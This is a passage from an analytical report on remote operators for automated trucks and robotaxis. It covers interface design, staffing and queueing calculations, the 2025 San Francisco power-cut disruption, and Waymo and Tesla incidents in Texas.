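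Before showing the truck's plan, the screen could ask the operator whether the exit lane has room for the whole trailer. An experiment from outside transport supports this idea. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people make decisions about the nutrients in meals with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. They tested three ways of making people think for themselves, including having them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. Taken together, these methods reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least.

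The road-works participants likewise preferred the method that left most of the planning to the vehicle. A company that chooses its interface based on operators' preferences may therefore get one that encourages them to approve manoeuvres too easily. Asking operators for an observation takes time, perhaps several seconds per request, so it is best kept for manoeuvres that are hard to undo. It also works only if the engineers ask about the right thing, because an operator busy measuring the exit lane may pay less attention to a motorcycle.

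Reisinger's result on lead time supports showing the operator a replay of the preceding seconds, although his participants took over the driving and the benefit may have come from the extra time itself. A replay could show, for example, a cyclist the truck has just passed. Ten seconds of footage would take five to watch at double speed, and the truck could prepare the clip while the request waits for a free operator. Because an operator could mistake old traffic for current traffic, the live picture should stay visible throughout, the replay needs a clear label, and the truck should base the approval's expiry time on the live image. Waymo's staff can already rewind the camera feeds, but an operator who suspects nothing has little reason to do so. Showing the clip automatically avoids that problem.

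One of the designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested made people wait before they saw the AI's suggestion. This is weak support for a minimum viewing time, which would lock the approve button for a few seconds, because an operator can spend those seconds looking at another truck. The delay would also use up the gap in traffic if approval means "go now". A better version would unlock the button only after the operator has opened every camera view that matters for the turn. The case for this also rests on argument, and opening a view doesn't prove that the operator looked at it.

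**Inserted test cases.** Airports insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags to keep screeners alert. A truck company could similarly mix recorded scenes with unsafe plans into the ordinary requests and make sure that no answer to a test reaches a truck. If an operator answers 200 requests a shift and one plan in 10,000 is unsafe, they would see a real unsafe plan about once every 50 shifts. Adding four tests a shift would raise the share of unsafe plans they see to about 2%.

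That may not be enough, because people in the baggage experiments still missed many targets when 1% or 2% of bags contained one. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that several other remedies failed but short periods of retraining worked. Targets were common during retraining, and people learned immediately whether they had been right. The benefit lasted when targets became rare again. A control room could start each shift with a few minutes of practice in which half the plans are unsafe, and repeat the practice after breaks.

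Tests also let the company estimate the share of unsafe plans its operators catch, which it can't measure in normal operation. If operators catch 60 of 100 unsafe test plans, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The tests must look like ordinary requests, or operators will learn to recognise them. They should also run at quiet times, so that no real truck has to wait while an operator handles a recording.

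**A second operator.** Two operators who judge independently should catch more unsafe plans than one. If each misses 40% of unsafe plans and either can refuse, together they would miss only 16%, but they would wrongly reject about 2% of sound plans instead of 1%. However, *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) reported that two-person crews in a flight simulation were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation hadn't flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. Crew members can influence each other, so a control room should send the request to two operators separately and hide each one's answer from the other. Even then, both would see the same video and the same proposal, so they would tend to make the same mistakes and would miss more than 16% of unsafe plans.

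Some misses happen because people answer too quickly and realise it a moment later. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer. Other researchers found that with more realistic baggage pictures, people still missed many rare targets despite being able to correct their answers. A "withdraw" button, which lets the operator cancel an approval, is easy to provide when the approval means "go when clear", because the truck may wait 20 seconds or more for a gap, but the button loses its value almost as soon as the truck moves off.

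## How many trucks can one operator serve?

One operator can serve perhaps 15 to 30 trucks on an ordinary day, if each truck sends two requests an hour and each answer takes 45 seconds. If a power cut or a closed road makes half the fleet send requests at once, the company may need one operator for every four trucks. These figures come from the worked examples below, because truck companies don't publish the numbers that would show their real ratios.

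### What a higher ratio saves

A company with one remote operator per truck saves little labour, because it has only moved the driver to an office. Suppose an operator costs $40 an hour. Supervision then costs $40 per truck-hour with one truck per operator, $4 with ten and $1.33 with thirty. Nearly all the saving comes from the first ten trucks. Going from ten to thirty saves another $2.67 per truck-hour, and if an idle truck costs $100 an hour, that saving disappears once each truck waits an extra 96 seconds per hour.

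Einride has advertised a ratio of ten trucks per operator for years. The World Economic Forum's *Sweden has launched a driverless, electric delivery truck* (2019) reported that one operator could supervise and control up to ten Einride vehicles at once. In the demonstration that Einride released in April 2020, one operator handled two trucks at a customer's site, with ten as an eventual goal (Kane, *Einride Demonstrates One Operator-Multiple Vehicle Capability*, 2020). Einride's founder, Robert Falck, said that operators could already control several vehicles, but that switching between them had not been instantaneous (FreightWaves, *One human operator, many autonomous trucks (with video)*, 2020).

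Einride also claimed that sharing operators could extend a fleet's working day from 8 to 24 hours, raise productivity by up to 200% and cut the hourly cost of transport by 30%. The 200% gain comes entirely from tripling the hours, so it requires trucks that can work all night and operators on duty throughout.

Its current deployments are far below ten trucks per operator. In Ohio, "a remote operator" monitors two trucks, according to EASE Logistics, but it is unclear from this wording whether one person watches both. In Edermünde, a single truck has at least one technical supervisor and an escort driver, so it has more staff than a conventional truck unless the supervisor also watches vehicles elsewhere.

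The ratio also depends on whether operators monitor the trucks continuously or only respond to requests for help. Einride's 2020 system prompted the operator when a truck needed help, Heavy Duty Trucking reported, but the company now describes its operators as actively observing. With ten trucks, an operator who has to spot trouble unprompted can give each one only six seconds of attention a minute. Prompts let the operator concentrate on one truck and ignore the other nine until another prompt arrives.

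### Ratios and request rates in the letters to Senator Markey

Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles request help and what policies they have on operator-to-vehicle ratios. None gave a request rate or a ratio in its reply letter.

| Company | Request rate | Staff and ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | "Varies" | Two centres; no staff numbers or ratio |
| May Mobility | Withheld as confidential; says it changes continually | "Relatively small number" of agents; ratio withheld |
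| Motional | Not given | One centre; no staff numbers or ratio |
| Nuro | Not given | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Two centres; no staff numbers or ratio |
| Waymo | Withheld as confidential; says the rate per mile has fallen | About 70 agents on duty for over 3,000 cars; ratio policy withheld |
| Zoox | Not given | Several centres; no staff numbers or ratio |

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its cars' remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The cars have become better at getting round obstacles relative to other problems, but the total number of requests could have fallen or risen.

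Waymo's ratio of one agent to 43 cars includes cars that are parked or charging. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour an agent is on duty. Six trucks at 55 mph cover almost the same distance in an hour. A truck operator should be able to handle more miles than a Waymo agent, because motorways have far fewer junctions per mile than city streets, but a truck company can't simply copy the figure of 43.

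Waymo's cars can resolve most of their requests for help without an operator, but a truck that must have approval for a turn has to wait for one. Each of these decision points therefore takes up an operator's time on every trip, whatever the software's confidence level.

### How decision points use up an operator's time

The load on the control room is the average number of operators busy at once. For $N$ trucks that each send $r$ requests an hour, with answers that take $s$ seconds, it is

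$$a = \frac{N\,r\,s}{3600}.$$

If thirty trucks each make two requests an hour and each answer takes 45 seconds, one operator is busy for 45 minutes of every hour, a load of 0.75. Because requests arrive irregularly, trucks sometimes queue even though the operator has 15 free minutes in the hour.

The standard queueing formulas assume that requests arrive independently and at random, that answer times vary randomly around the average (many short ones and a few long ones), and that operators take requests in order. With one operator, the mean wait before anyone starts on a request is

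$$W_1 = \frac{a\,s}{1-a} = \frac{0.75 \times 45}{0.25} = 135 \text{ seconds}.$$

With two operators who share one queue, it is

$$W_2 = \frac{a^2 s}{4-a^2} \approx 7 \text{ seconds}.$$

The mean wait of 135 seconds with one operator is sensitive to the assumptions. If every answer took exactly 45 seconds, the mean wait would be about 68 seconds. The formula also assumes an unlimited fleet. In a real fleet of 30, a waiting truck doesn't send new requests, which would reduce the 135 seconds to about 82. Either way, a second operator removes most of the wait.

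Each additional request per truck per hour adds the same 0.375 to the load, but the waits grow faster and faster:

| Requests per truck per hour | Load | Mean wait, one operator | Mean wait, two operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 27 s | 2 s |
| 2 | 0.75 | 135 s | 7 s |
| 3 | 1.125 | Queue keeps growing | 21 s |
| 4 | 1.5 | Queue keeps growing | 58 s |
| 5 | 1.875 | Queue keeps growing | 327 s |

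Adding one fixed confirmation point to a route may have almost no effect, but adding a third may have a serious one. The company should therefore estimate how many requests a new point will generate before adding it.

Each operator can serve more trucks in a larger fleet. Three hundred trucks with the same pattern of requests need ten operators to keep the mean wait below 6 seconds, or 30 trucks per operator instead of 15. When all ten operators are busy, one becomes free every 4.5 seconds on average, compared with every 22.5 seconds when there are two.

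### Switching between trucks

The 45 seconds has to include everything that keeps the operator from attending to the next truck, such as opening the cameras and understanding an unfamiliar scene. In 2020, Einride made the technical part of switching faster, but the operator still has to work out what is happening around the new truck.

If the operator keeps watching a truck while it finds a gap and clears the junction, each request takes another 33 seconds, or 78 seconds in total. The load rises from 0.75 to 1.3, and the mean wait with two operators rises from 7 to 57 seconds. A company that wants the operator to be able to withdraw an approval has to allow for this extra time.

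The company can reduce switching by giving each operator a fixed group of trucks. With 15 trucks each and no sharing, the mean wait in the example rises to 27 seconds, because one operator may have a queue while the other is idle. But an operator who knows the trucks and their routes may answer faster. If answering took 30 seconds on average, the mean wait would be 10 seconds, and trucks would get their answers after 40 seconds on average, compared with 52 in the shared system. No published trial shows whether familiarity saves that much time.

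Waymo's remote agents return to a shared pool after each answer, but Waymo sends each request only to an agent certified for that kind of task. This is sensible for safety, though it divides the pool. If a truck company certified only one operator per shift for long-vehicle turns, all requests about those turns would queue for that operator, even when others were free.

### Which truck should operators answer first?

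Operators should first help the truck that is most dangerous to leave waiting. They should help a truck stranded in a live lane before one waiting behind a stop line, even if the stranded truck's request came later.

Answering urgent requests first delays the other trucks only slightly. Suppose one request in ten is urgent, and a single operator finishes the current answer before taking the next urgent request. At the load of 0.75, the mean wait for urgent requests falls from 135 to 36 seconds, while the mean wait for ordinary requests rises from 135 to 146 seconds. The system also needs a limit on how often urgent requests can overtake an ordinary one, or a truck at a quiet junction could wait indefinitely when many urgent requests arrive.

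It is harder to choose which truck to answer first when trucks block each other, as some of Waymo's cars did in San Francisco. Smith warns in his Stanford CIS post that such blockages may be difficult for a system that treats each vehicle as independent. If three trucks are lined up at a depot gate, answering the last one first won't get any of them moving. The screen should show the operator which truck is blocking the others.

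### Shifts and breaks

The ratio of trucks to operators on duty is a poor guide to how many operators a company must employ. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, alternating three-day and four-day weeks, according to Interiano. That averages 3.5 shifts a week, so it takes four people to keep one operator on duty day and night. On this rota, a fleet of 30 trucks with two operators on duty needs eight operators in total, or one for every 3.75 trucks, before allowing for holidays and illness.

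Breaks also need cover. May Mobility's agents take 10 minutes off for every 75 they work, as well as half an hour for lunch. They are available for 6 hours and 55 minutes of an 8-hour-15-minute shift, so the company needs about 1.2 people on shift for each seat it wants to keep filled. In the example, when one of the two operators goes to lunch, the mean wait rises towards the one-operator figure of 135 seconds.

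Tesla's staff typically spend 7.5 hours of each shift in active work. Waymo's sample shifts last nine hours and overlap by an hour, which gives agents time to hand over. Aurora's 12-hour shift is the longest in the letters. In the example, each of the two operators would answer about 360 requests in a 12-hour shift, and nearly all of the requests would be sound. The companies have not published error rates by hour, which would show when operators begin to approve requests too easily.

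### When many trucks ask for the same reason

The queueing formulas fail when one event causes many requests. Suppose a motorway closes and 15 of the 30 trucks ask at once. Two operators who each take exactly 45 seconds per answer handle two trucks per round. The last truck therefore waits seven rounds, or 315 seconds, before anyone starts on its request, though the average load over the day could still be a comfortable 0.75.

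Expiring approvals can make such a peak worse, because heavy traffic leaves fewer usable gaps. If half the approvals expire unused, each turn needs two on average, so the work doubles when operators have the least time. A truck whose request times out and goes to a second operator should keep its original place in the queue, so that the control room doesn't count one problem twice.

### The San Francisco power cut

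On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described the events in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. In all, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal and agents took longer to answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

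According to the filing, a car that requests confirmation at a dark signal waits until an agent responds. Waymo was therefore using a method very close to request-and-confirm at these junctions, and some cars remained stopped there because no agent answered.

The long delays probably came from repeated requests. Cars that got an answer drove on to the next dark signal and some asked again, which kept refilling the queue. If all 829 cars had asked just once, at the same moment, and 70 agents had taken 30 seconds per answer, the last car would have waited only about five and a half minutes. This estimate is rough because the figure of 70 dates from February 2026 and those agents also serve other cities.

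San Francisco's transport agency described the effects in its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because stopping new trips doesn't remove the cars already on the street.

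These are official city records, not a regulator's findings. The city was arguing for stricter rules, and it acknowledges that its records can't separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It also believes that busy staff left many incidents unreported. Waymo points out that its 1,593 stops of two minutes or more include ordinary traffic jams. It had refused to disclose that number at a hearing three weeks earlier, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

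KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) referred to more than 1,500 robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reported that the cars lost contact when the 5G network failed, whereas Waymo, in its filing, blames the number of requests. The cause matters because extra staff can shorten a queue but can't answer a car that has no connection.

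Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's trouble during the San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for compulsory backup staff. Both criticisms fit Waymo's timeline, since the first signals failed about five hours before the surge.

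Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole area as having no power, which reduces the number of confirmations the cars need. One decision by a person can replace hundreds of separate answers, but a wrong or late decision then affects every car in the area.

The wider problem may not be solved yet. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were again involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July 2026, and that the mayor asked for state standards for major events and emergencies. The gridlock alone doesn't show that requests overwhelmed the agents again.

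### A staffing rule for peaks

For a sudden burst, the company has to decide how many trucks could ask at once and how long the last one can wait. Let $f$ be the share of the fleet affected and $T$ the longest acceptable wait. Each operator can start one answer immediately and another every $s$ seconds, so the number of operators needed is at least

$$c = \frac{f\,N}{1+\lfloor T/s \rfloor},$$

rounded up, where the brackets mean that $T/s$ is rounded down. For 15 simultaneous requests in the fleet of 30, with 45-second answers, this gives:

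| Longest acceptable wait | Operators needed | Trucks in the fleet per operator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2 |
| 1 minute | 8 | 3.75 |
| 2 minutes | 5 | 6 |
| 3 minutes | 3 | 10 |
| 6 minutes | 2 | 15 |

The company needs additional staff to handle any requests from the other 15 trucks. Apart from rounding, the ratio $N/c$ depends only on $f$, $T$ and $s$, so here a larger fleet needs as many operators per truck as a smaller one. The fleet of 300 trucks with ten operators has shorter waits on an ordinary day, but if 150 of its trucks send requests at once, the last waits ten and a half minutes. This is twice as long as in the small fleet, because the large fleet has fewer operators per truck.

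A long event such as the San Francisco power cut needs a second calculation. If an affected truck drives for $Z$ seconds between requests, it needs an operator for $s$ seconds out of every $Z+s$. The control room can keep up only if

$$c > \frac{f\,N\,s}{Z+s}.$$

With 15 trucks that each meet a dark signal every six minutes, the result is 1.7, so two operators can just keep up and three would give some slack. The company should staff for the larger of the two calculated numbers.

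$f$ can be much higher for trucks than for robotaxis spread over several cities. A company that runs all its trucks between Dallas and Houston should assume that one road closure could affect most of them. It can lower $f$ by staggering departures and using more than one route. These measures also help if a faulty software update makes every truck uncertain at the same junction.

The table also shows that if trucks have somewhere they can safely wait six minutes instead of one, the company needs two operators for the burst instead of eight. A truck waiting behind a stop line may block other drivers, so a lay-by before the junction is better. While it waits, the truck should keep checking whether it still needs the answer, and cancel the request if the rules let it resolve the question alone.

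Reserve staff can cover part of a shortage of operators if they arrive before the waits become too long. A supervisor in the next room can help with a short burst of requests, but someone who needs 20 minutes to log in from home can help only with a long event. Reserve staff also need the right certification and recent practice, which they won't get if the company calls on them only twice a year. San Francisco asked regulators to make companies test their emergency plans in exercises with public agencies, and a truck company could use these exercises to measure how quickly its reserve staff start work.

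The control room can also reduce the number of trucks that will need help. Zoox told Markey that it cuts the number of available robotaxis when its remote staff are too busy. A freight dispatcher can do this more easily, because a loaded truck can wait in the yard for an hour without stranding a passenger. The dispatcher should stop departures as soon as requests for help start to rise, since trucks already on the motorway may take hours to reach the next depot.

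## What do incidents with remote assistance show?

The four best-documented incidents show that a remote operator's mistake can lead to an illegal manoeuvre or a collision, and that the vehicle's own software doesn't always prevent it. They don't show how often this happens. All four involved robotaxis in Texas between July 2025 and May 2026. No comparable incident with a truck appears to be public.

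### The school bus in Austin

Six vehicles, including a Waymo car, passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped at about 7:55 a.m. in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes each way and no central divider. It was daylight and the road was dry. The Waymo car was coming the other way and, according to the NTSB, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane between it and the Waymo car.

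The stationary car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before the agent wrongly answered "No". The Waymo car drove on, and the car behind it followed.

The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the passing traffic prompted the car's question. The NTSB gives the order of events but not the reason for the question. If Reuters is right, the software treated other drivers' behaviour as evidence that it might have misread the bus. The agent may have reasoned the same way, since someone who sees other cars pass a bus could easily assume its signals are off. A truck's operator could make the same mistake at roadworks where other drivers ignore a temporary sign.

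The NTSB has not published what the agent saw or how long the answer took. Connection delay is an unlikely cause, because the car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the question, and the stop arms were still out when it drove off. Even a picture several seconds old should have shown them. Poor video quality is more plausible, since video at a low frame rate, for example, could miss some of the flashes.

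Automation bias is also an unlikely explanation. The car's question suggested that this was a school bus with active signals, and the agent disagreed.

Making "No" the answer that released the car was one fault in the question. Another was that it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean either that the agent mistook the bus for another vehicle or that the agent thought the signals were off. Two separate questions would have shown which, and the car could have compared each answer with its own estimate.

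The answer may not have caused the violation. Waymo had recalled its cars a month earlier because they could pass school buses after first slowing or stopping for them, so this car might have driven on without an answer. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, calls it an incident triggered by a remote assistant. That is the natural reading of the events, but one would need the car's logs to know what the software would have done after a "Yes".

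### What Waymo changed, and where the investigations stand

NHTSA began examining how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses in October 2025, and Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. Waymo said it had already installed the new software on all of them by mid-November, so the car on East Oltorf Street should have had the known fix before the incident.

It is unclear what Waymo changed in its remote assistance after 12 January. Its letter to Senator Markey describes a general policy of "instant decertification for mistakes", with remedial training before an agent returns to live work. This policy may correct one agent's habits, but the next agent would still get the same badly worded question.

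Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that a Waymo car illegally passed another Austin school bus on 25 March. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall has fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not said how many involved an answer from remote staff. If several did, better bus-detection software would solve only part of the problem.

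The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the agency expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months, so a final report is unlikely before early 2027. School Bus Fleet's title *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is therefore premature. The agent gave a wrong answer, but the NTSB may find that the question, the picture or the software contributed.

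### Tesla's remotely driven cars

The other three incidents are collisions in which Tesla staff were driving a robotaxi remotely. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes them using the reports Tesla filed with NHTSA.

Two Tesla robotaxis crashed in Austin after the safety monitor on board asked for remote help. In July 2025, a car would not move forward, so the remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that neither car was carrying passengers.

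In the Houston crash of May 2026, an operator was getting a stopped car out of a dead-end residential road when the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. The crash caused minor damage and no injuries.

All three speeds were below Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving. The limit probably reduced the damage, but it didn't stop the cars from hitting obstacles. In its letter to Markey, Tesla describes its safeguards but doesn't mention one that would stop the car before it hits something. If Tesla had such a safeguard, it failed to prevent the collisions with the fence and the barricade.

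Companies file crash reports only about crashes, so every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek remarks. The three cases are about one in seven of Tesla's 22 reports, a substantial share, but operators may also have moved many cars without hitting anything.

On the evidence so far, remote staff did not contribute to a Waymo car's collision with a child in Santa Monica, California, which is sometimes discussed alongside these cases. The car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit the child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote agent became involved after the collision, calling the emergency services and directing the car to the kerb.

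### Where the fault lay

The table lists the likely faults in the four Texas cases. The entries are provisional because investigators have not published the operators' video or the connection logs for any of the cases.

| Case | Question | View | Person | Link | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus, Austin | Combined two questions; "No" released the car | Unknown | Wrong answer | Delay unlikely; poor picture possible | Did not hold the car back |
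| Fence, Austin | None; remote driving | Unknown | Drove over the kerb | Unknown | Missing or ineffective |
| Barricade, Austin | None; remote driving | Unknown | Drove into it | Unknown | Missing or ineffective |
| Tree stump, Houston | None; remote driving | Stump hidden | Continued across the grass | Unknown | Did not prevent contact |

The Houston operator is the easiest to excuse, because a driver in the car might also have missed the stump. But the operator chose to leave the road surface, and an operator who can't see what is under the grass should send someone to the car instead.

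Remote assistance can also fail because no agent answers, as in the San Francisco power cut. A company could reduce that risk by telling its agents to answer faster, but they might then make more mistakes like the one in Austin, so it needs to measure both unanswered requests and mistakes.

### What the Senate inquiry asked and what stayed undisclosed

On 3 February 2026, Markey (2026) sent 14 questions to each of seven companies. He asked for their request rates, which none disclosed, and for every recorded crash, near miss or disengagement to which remote assistance had contributed, with the date, the outcome and what the company had changed. Only Motional directly answered the question about incidents.

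| Company | Reply about incidents |
|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Repeated that its specialists only advise; neither described an incident nor said there had been none |
| May Mobility | Withheld the information as confidential; pointed to federal crash data |
| Motional | Said there had been no such crash or near miss |
| Nuro | Did not address remote assistance; claimed no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million autonomous miles |
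| Tesla | Left the question out |
| Waymo | Withheld the information as confidential |
| Zoox | Said its federal crash reports would include any such role |

Waymo replied to Markey five weeks after its car had passed the bus in Austin. Tesla replied on 26 March, after two of its cars had crashed while being driven remotely. The public learned about those crashes only in May, when Tesla stopped redacting the descriptions in its federal reports. Neither company mentioned its incidents to him, so a missing answer doesn't show that a company has had no incidents. This also applies to Aurora, although nothing suggests that it has had one.

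The federal crash data that May Mobility and Zoox rely on would not have included the Austin school-bus case, because there was no crash; the evidence came from cameras on the bus. Even when there is a crash, the remote operator's role can be hard to find in the data. Tesla entered a remote operator in the relevant field only for Houston, so a search of that field would miss the two Austin crashes. A reader would have to read the written descriptions, such as the 17 that EVwire has reproduced.

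The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked in its report whether the agent in the Austin case had a US driving licence and whether delay had made the picture out of date. Neither a missing licence nor delay is a likely cause, because the agent worked in Michigan and the staff without US licences whom Waymo described work in the Philippines. The office also asked why the car followed unsafe guidance, which is the important question.

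On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry's remote operations. He conceded that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important extra safeguard. NHTSA's November recall query is much narrower, covering one company's behaviour around one kind of vehicle. However, the agency also wants to find the causes of the later incidents, which could include wrong answers from agents.

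### Why nobody outside the companies can compute an error rate

An error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers. The public knows neither number for any company.

Under plausible assumptions, estimates of the error rate for Waymo's remote agents differ by a factor of 1,000. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so agents would receive about 208,000 requests a year if its cars sent one every 1,000 miles, or 2.08 million if they sent one every 100 miles. If the Austin answer were the only wrong one in a year, the error rate would be between 1 in 208,000 and 1 in 2.08 million. But that answer came to light because the bus had cameras, and there may have been others that nobody filmed. With 100 wrong answers a year, the rate could be as high as 1 in 2,080.

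Counting every request would also make agents look more accurate than they are. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. Suppose a car resolves 900 of 1,000 requests by itself and acts on the agent's answer in the other 100, and one of those 100 answers is wrong. The error rate is 0.1% of requests but 1% of the answers that affected the driving. Including easy questions has a similar effect. Waymo's agents also check whether a car is clean or occupied, and thousands of correct answers to such questions could hide a poor record on harder ones, such as those about school buses.

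Companies also need to define what they count. Markey's letter cites a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly said he had to intervene about 30 times a day, while Waymo reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles for 2020. The figures may count different events, since an agent can help a car without switching off its automated driving.

Motional's statement that it has had no crash or near miss is hard to interpret for the same reason. By the rule of thumb used earlier for turns, 1,000 answers without a mistake would be consistent with a true rate of 3 mistakes in 1,000. Motional has not said how many answers its agents have given. Markey's office also notes that Motional's cars typically have a person supervising on board, who could prevent a mistake from becoming a crash.

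The companies probably have much of the missing data. According to their letters, Waymo measures its agents' "correctness and handling time", May Mobility searches a database of remote interactions for sessions that could have gone better, and Aurora keeps performance metrics on its specialists. They could publish how many answers their vehicles acted on, by type of question, and the share that reviewers found wrong. They fear that competitors would learn from such figures, but a regulator could collect the data in confidence and publish industry totals.

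Even a reliable error rate wouldn't show whether remote assistance makes vehicles safer, since that also depends on what the vehicles would have done without it.

### Koopman's six roles and the companies' reply

In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* (April 2026), Koopman argues that remote staff who don't steer still do part of the driving. They help decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus or whether a traffic light is red. He considers the argument over whether to call them "drivers" or "assistants" too crude, and he and the journalist Junko Yoshida propose looking at what each person does.

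Koopman distinguishes six roles that a person can perform either on site or remotely. The examples in the table apply his scheme to trucks.

| Role | What the person does | Example with a truck |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one part of the driving | Steers the truck onto a motorway |
| Supervisor | Watches all the time and must notice trouble unprompted | Stops a truck that is drifting out of its lane |
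| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a plan | Approves a left turn |
| Responder | Deals with an open-ended problem | Works out how to free a stuck truck |
| Standby | Stays ready to take on another role | Waits for the next request |
| Maintainer | Diagnoses faults and keeps the vehicle fit to drive | Judges whether a warning light should end the trip |

In a request-and-confirm system, the remote operator decides whether to approve a manoeuvre. An operator in this role who approves a turn isn't responsible for spotting a tyre fire ten minutes later, because monitoring the truck is a supervisor's job. A company that expects one person to do both jobs has to give them time to watch the truck between requests.

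Koopman's main argument is that a vehicle with enough confidence in its own decision wouldn't need to request an answer from a person. The request is pointless unless the answer can change what the vehicle does, and if it can, the person who gives it has a duty to take care.

The companies reply that their staff only advise and that the automated system makes every driving decision. Aurora gave this answer when Markey asked about incidents. Waymo adds that its agents don't monitor cars as aircraft dispatchers do flights, and that a car may request help even when it could confidently proceed. The industry's best practice, from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, likewise states that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions such as the dynamic driving task. Koopman objects that recognising an object or reading a traffic signal is part of that task.

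An outside company, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo's remote assistance for Waymo in 2025. According to Waymo, the auditors visited a remote assistance site, examined the training and confirmed that the work met the industry's definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. This supports the claim that agents don't drive the cars. Waymo reports no finding on how often the agents answer correctly, and the audit came before the Austin incident.

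The companies are right that advising a car differs from steering it, and the difference greatly affects how much delay matters. Koopman's argument is slightly oversimplified, because it can be sensible for a car to request a second opinion that rarely changes anything, just as a pilot asks a colleague to check a setting. But he is right about the cases in which the opinion does change something. Aurora's statement that its specialists only advise doesn't answer Markey's question, which explicitly included incidents caused by advice.

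Koopman points out that a badly designed system can make human mistakes inevitable, and he considers it unjust for companies to put all the blame for such mistakes on the operator. In the Austin case, that would mean examining whoever wrote the question as well as the operator who answered it.

### How far robotaxi incidents apply to trucks

The lesson about questions and answers applies to trucks almost unchanged. A truck's operator also judges a distant scene from video, and the truck may act on a fact that it can't verify. Trucks meet school buses on local roads too, and a long vehicle that wrongly passes one takes longer to get past the children.

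The Tesla crashes are more relevant to Kodiak's trucks than to trucks like Aurora's, which nobody can steer remotely. Kodiak's operators guide trucks at low speed through places such as construction zones, where one of the Teslas hit a barricade. Kodiak says its software keeps running its checks while the operator steers, which should help if the software can detect the obstacle. The operator also has to allow for the trailer, which may cut across a kerb that the tractor has cleared.

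A low speed limit protects less when the vehicle is heavy. A fully loaded American tractor-trailer can weigh about 36 tonnes, roughly 18 times as much as a 2-tonne car, so at 8 mph it has roughly 18 times the kinetic energy of the car at the same speed. It could flatten a fence that stopped a car and hit whatever was behind it. A truck in a dead end like the one in Houston might also be unable to turn round, and the company would then need to send a driver.

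Robotaxi incidents can't be used to predict how often truck operators will make mistakes, because trucks spend more of their time on motorways and would send their operators different requests. If a company required approval for every turn, for example, its operators would handle a kind of request that Waymo's agents may never receive.

In all four Texas cases, the remote operator also released a stopped vehicle, and the operator's role is easy to see because the vehicle was waiting for help. If an operator approves a bad turn that the truck was ready to make anyway, investigators may blame the software for the crash and overlook that the operator could have prevented it. A truck company could find such mistakes, including those that didn't end in a crash, by searching its sensor logs for approved turns during which another vehicle slowed sharply, and then checking what the operator could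 have seen.

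## What does the law require of the operator and the vehicle?

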